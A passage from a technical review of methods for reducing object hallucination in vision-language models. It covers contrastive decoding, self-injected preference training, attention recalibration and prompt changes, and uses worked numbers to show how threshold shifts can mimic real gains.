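The share of "yes" answers on the random set is also almost the same, at about 39% for both. This is probably because subtracting the second set of logits widens the gaps between tokens, so sampling nearly always draws the top one. For this model, taking the most probable token works as well as NoLan-Plus and needs no second run. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, NoLan-Plus beat the greedy scores by 0.6 to 2.0 points, which could be a real gain or a difference between two groups' software.

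Its effect on counting varied by model. On MME, a general test of vision-language models, the counting score rose from 124.7 to 151.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and fell from 75.3 to 65.0 for InstructBLIP.

### Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no"

A model's score on yes-or-no questions can rise without the model getting better at telling whether an object is in a picture. Suppose its log-odds for "yes" are 4, 3, 2 and 0.5 for four objects that are present, and 1, 0.8, −1 and −3 for four that are absent. It answers "yes" whenever the number is above zero, so it gets six of the eight right. Subtracting 1.2 from every number corrects both false "yes" answers but turns one correct "yes" into a wrong "no", which raises the score to seven. The model still ranks the eight objects in the same order, and the subtraction used no information from the picture.

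Yin and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding (VCD), an earlier method that adds noise to the image instead of removing the image, makes the model say "yes" more often, although one would expect a method against hallucination to make it say "no" more often. The table compares VCD with greedy decoding, the baseline, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO photographs and on another collection, GQA. The last two columns are derived from the published figures, which is possible because half of the questions are about objects that are present.

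| Test | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

VCD made the model say more often that absent objects were present in both tests. Accuracy rose on the first test only because the model had been answering "yes" too rarely. The model mostly answers "no" when the picture is full of noise, so subtracting the logits from the noisy picture pushes the answer toward "yes".

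Two deliberately crude alternatives worked about as well as VCD. On the first test, adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6%, and changing every close call to "yes" gave 89.6%, which was higher than VCD's score.

VCD and similar methods also improve on sampling because they exclude any token whose probability is below some fraction, often a tenth, of the top token's. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 8.8% to "yes" and 91.2% to "no" when asked about an absent phone. Sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The rule excludes "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the model always answers "no". This rule alone, without a second run, produced most of the improvement.

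In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared how VCD changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's false and true "yes" answers on 9,000 POPE questions. VCD raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.32 for the false answers and 3.60 for the true ones, and it pushed 96.5% of the false answers further toward "yes". How much VCD changed an answer was almost unrelated to whether that answer was wrong (AUC 0.523). Adding the best single constant to the log-odds of "yes" on every question gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested.

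The result was no better for captions, which involve no "yes" or "no". With VCD, 57.2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 50.0% with plain greedy decoding and 51.4% when Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction with random numbers of similar size.

Neither critique covered NoLan, and the first objection applies less to it. Without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" to about 48% of POPE's questions, so subtracting those logits doesn't push answers strongly toward "yes" or "no". Other variants may do better. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.4% in POPE accuracy over greedy decoding. A shift in the threshold could explain that gain, but not the paper's finding that the share of InstructBLIP's captions mentioning an absent object fell from 58% to 42%.

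### Training on invented mistakes

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes it favor the better one. The pairs usually come from people or from a stronger model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, have the model make its own, with a method they call APASI:

1. The model describes thousands of pictures. Software lists the objects in each description and builds a *co-occurrence graph*, which records how often the model mentions any two objects together.
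2. The software selects about a fifth of the sentences in a description for replacement. It favors later sentences, where hallucinations are more common.
3. It picks an object that often accompanies the ones in the remaining sentences but is missing from the description, such as a fork, and begins a new sentence with "A fork appears".
4. The model completes the sentence without seeing the picture.
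5. Training teaches the model to prefer the original description to the altered one.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [change for the original − change for the altered version])

"Change" is the description's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall because the altered version becomes less likely, even if the original becomes no more likely.

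Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 descriptions cut the share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 51.0% to 38.1%, and training on 130,000 cut it to 23.2%. With the smaller set, scores on three general benchmarks rose by 3 to 4 points. One round of training took about 520 minutes on eight graphics processors, or 69 processor-hours. That is a lot more computation than a decoding rule needs, but the training happens only once.

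The F1 score on POPE hardly changed, from 85.9 to 85.6 with the smaller set and 85.0 with the larger one. The model therefore mentioned fewer absent objects without becoming better at answering whether an object was there. Step 3 may be part of the reason, because it checks that the fork is missing from the *description*. If the picture contains a fork that the model didn't mention, training penalizes a true statement, and a model can learn from this to say less, which also improves its CHAIR score.

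Khayatan and colleagues used preference training to train models not to accept false assumptions in questions. For example, a question might ask about the logo on a cap that isn't there. The table shows their results for two models. The last two rows come from CP-Bench, a separate test that also includes questions whose assumptions are true.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects confirmed | 94.9% → 84.3% | 93.3% → 92.0% |
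| Expected but absent objects denied | 58.5% → 81.3% | 85.3% → 84.8% |
| False assumptions rejected | 5.9% → 84.7% | 58.0% → 82.8% |
| CP-Bench, false assumption | 0.5% → 73.5% | 19.2% → 75.0% |
| CP-Bench, true assumption | 100% → 72.4% | 88.0% → 69.6% |

The first two rows for LLaVA look like a good trade, a gain of about 23 points for a loss of 11. But this is almost exactly what answering "no" more often would produce. Under the standard model of yes-or-no decisions, the one behind the earlier estimate for the radiologists, a change of threshold that lowered the first figure to 84.3% would by itself have raised the second to about 80%. That leaves roughly one point for any improvement in telling present objects from absent ones. (The same calculation is kinder to retraining only the language model head, where a change of threshold predicts 77% of masked objects denied and the actual figure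 was 84.2%.)

Rejecting false assumptions is a more substantial change. Qwen2-VL gained 56 points on questions with false assumptions but lost 18 on questions with true ones, so its overall score improves only if at least a quarter of the questions contain a false assumption. That proportion might occur in a test of hallucination, but it seems unlikely when people ask about their own photographs.

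### Shifting attention

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, leave the weights and the decoding alone and adjust attention as the model runs. Their method, SADI, works on the raw attention scores that each head gives to the image positions, before softmax turns them into weights:

1. At each position, take the size of every head's score, ignoring its sign, and find the median, *C*.
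2. Measure how much the heads disagree at that position. The more they disagree, the larger the permitted correction, *α*.
3. Give each head a number *M* between 0 and 1 according to how far it is from the median.
4. Replace the head's score with: old score + *α* × *C* × *M*.

Applying this to layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 53.0% to 20.4%. The baseline was greedy decoding, so the objection about sampling doesn't apply. An F1 score that also penalizes missed objects fell only from 76.7 to 76.4, so the captions didn't improve simply by leaving things out. The model ran 8% slower. VCD more than doubled the running time and left more absent objects in the captions than greedy decoding did. Above a certain strength, SADI over-corrects and the descriptions lose detail.

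This is one of the largest improvements on captions among the methods described here, though the preference training of Khayatan and colleagues cut the same model's figure further, from 53% to 14.8%. Xu and colleagues report that SADI raised F1 on POPE from 79.7 to 86.7, but this result is less impressive than it looks because Lu and colleagues measured 85.9 for the same model with no correction.

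It is less clear why it works. Xu and colleagues believe that some heads start attending to irrelevant background and that the median redirects them to the right region. But the median ignores signs, so a patch with strongly negative values in most heads can receive the same boost as one with strongly positive values.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) questions a wider assumption behind such methods, that models invent objects when they give the image too little attention. Averaged over 5,000 photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B did give the image less attention when naming absent objects than when naming real ones. However, attention to the image declines as a caption gets longer, and absent objects tend to come late. At the same point in a caption, the model usually gave the image at least as much attention when naming absent objects as when naming real ones. An invented example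 shows how both can be true. Suppose the image gets 10 units of attention when the model names a real object early in a caption and 4 when it names one late, while the figures for absent objects are 11 and 5. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the absent ones come late, the average is 8.8 for real objects and 6.2 for absent ones.

Zohrabi and colleagues measured this in layers 5 to 18, the same layers SADI adjusts. SADI may still work by improving which parts of the image the heads attend to, which an average over the image wouldn't reveal. Zohrabi and colleagues' own method doesn't change the model's internals. It estimates how likely each object in a caption is to be absent from the image and uses these estimates to choose among several captions. They report fewer hallucinations than with methods that change attention. Other internal changes have passed the greedy-decoding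 check, including the activation steering in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### When text contradicts memory

The contrastive formula also applies to text, with a passage in place of the image. Researchers call this *context-aware decoding*. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital. Again using invented numbers, let the logits for "Warsaw" and "London" be 6.0 and 5.5 with the statement, and 7.0 and 1.0 without it. With *a* = 1, the adjusted logits are 5.0 and 10.0, so the model answers "London," as the prompt states.

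Whether giving a passage more weight is a correction depends on what the user wants. It is one if the question is about the passage, as when a model has to summarize a document that disagrees with what it learned. But in the earlier test with false sentences, four of the five models already accepted them almost every time, and giving the passage still more weight would make that worse. Jin, Cao and colleagues tried pruning the attention heads that favor memory, and whether that is a correction also depends on what the user wants.

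The formula also depends on the passage having moved the model in the right direction. In the programs with exchanged operators, it might well help a model that understood the rules but gave them too little weight, whereas it would amplify the mistake of a model that misapplied them.

### How the methods compare

Few of these methods have been tested on images with altered part counts like those in VLMBias and CounterCount. The table compares the main methods with two simple changes to the prompt: the warning about altered images that Alzahrani and colleagues used in CounterCount, and the 16 worked examples of Wang and colleagues. "Not tested" means that the developers' benchmarks did not include such images.

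| Method | What it needs | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLan | A second run, without the image | Not tested | POPE accuracy equal to greedy decoding (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Counting improved in LLaVA-1.5, worsened in InstructBLIP |
| APASI | 69 processor-hours per round | Not tested | Captions with absent objects 51.0% → 38.1%; POPE F1 down 0.3 | Gains also in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL |
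| Preference training on false assumptions | 20,000 pairs of answers | Not tested | Present objects confirmed: down 10.6 points (LLaVA-1.5), 1.3 (Qwen2-VL) | Pairs made by one model largely work for the other |
| SADI | Access to attention scores, 8% more time | Not tested | Captions with absent objects 53.0% → 20.4%; F1 down 0.3 | Three older model families; best layers vary with model size |
| Warning | One sentence | Up 4.3 points | Little change | Average of 16 models |
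| 16 worked examples | Labeled pictures in the prompt | Up 27.2 points | Up 2.9 points | Qwen3-VL 235B; smaller versions gained less |

Alzahrani and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of SADI on altered pictures. Increasing attention to the altered part raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but they had to tell the model where to look, which SADI does not do. A method that follows the majority of heads seems unlikely to find a third leg that most heads had overlooked.

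Disguising a familiar subject improves accuracy slightly. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) averaged 14 models on the four counting domains of VLMBias. Flipping the pictures raised accuracy from 11.6% to 13.3%, and replacing familiar names with unfamiliar ones raised it to 15.0%. The bias rate fell by 5.8 and 7.2 points respectively, so in both cases more than half of the answers that stopped matching the expectation were still wrong. Vo and colleagues tried removing the background, which is the only change to the pictures that raised accuracy much more, and it requires someone to cut out the subject first.

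Most of the evidence on ordinary pictures comes from models that are several generations old. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2025) is an exception. On Qwen3-VL 8B, its method kept general scores close to those of greedy decoding, while some rival methods lowered them. Qwen3-VL 8B also did best on POPE of the models tested, but it had higher CHAIR scores than the others, meaning it described more objects that weren't in the picture, so a developer who looked only at POPE would conclude that it hardly needed correcting.

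### What a working correction shows about the cause

We can't infer that the language prior caused errors just because subtracting it reduces them, and the odds rule shows why. Ren and colleagues make roughly this inference about NoLan.

On the log scale, the model's prior for the peacock favored two legs by 6.9 and the picture favored three by 4.6, so "two" won by 2.3. Doubling the weight of the picture gives 6.9 − 9.2 = −2.3, and the answer becomes "three". Halving the prior gives 3.45 − 4.6 = −1.15, which is also "three". The first result is always twice the second, whatever the numbers, so the two have the same sign and the corrections choose the same answer on every picture. No accuracy figure can therefore show whether the model underweights its evidence, as the first correction assumes, or has too strong a prior, as the second assumes.

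Subtracting 3 from the log-odds of "two" also flips the answer, but this correction is unrelated to peacocks or pictures. An image of two plain rectangles can distinguish it from the other corrections. If the model has no expectation about rectangles and the image favors "two" over "three" by 1, doubling the evidence or halving the prior keeps the answer at "two", but subtracting 3 changes it to "three". So a correction needs to be tested on inputs with no familiar answer as well as on ordinary ones.

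Where a correction acts doesn't reliably show what caused the error either, as the dispute over the language model head showed. APASI's success is similarly hard to interpret, because its invented sentences differ from accurate ones in several ways. They name objects that co-occur with the real ones, the model writes them without the picture, and they tend to come late in the description. The overall result doesn't show which of these mattered, and penalizing any kind of unsupported sentence might have worked nearly as well. Training models to decline when an image is missing reduces mirages, but this doesn't show that models miscount legs because they lack such training.

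Worked examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy on altered pictures without lowering it on ordinary ones, which shows that the model had usable evidence. A gain that came only from a shift in the threshold would not show this, however large it was.

Contrastive decoding might be more useful for measuring such evidence than for correcting answers. The smallest *a* that corrects an answer equals the strength of the prior divided by the strength of the evidence, minus 1. For the peacock, that is 6.9/4.6 − 1, or 0.5. If the image moved the model away from the right answer, no positive *a* corrects it, and the error arises before any weighing of expectation against evidence. A researcher could calculate this threshold for every error on VLMBias.

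The ordinary picture would have to serve as a control. In the first worked example, seeing the three-legged bird moved the log-odds toward "three" by 2.5, but seeing the ordinary bird also moved them toward "three" by 1.8. Only the remaining 0.7 is due to the third leg. That is evidence of about 2 to 1, much weaker than the 2.5 would suggest on its own.
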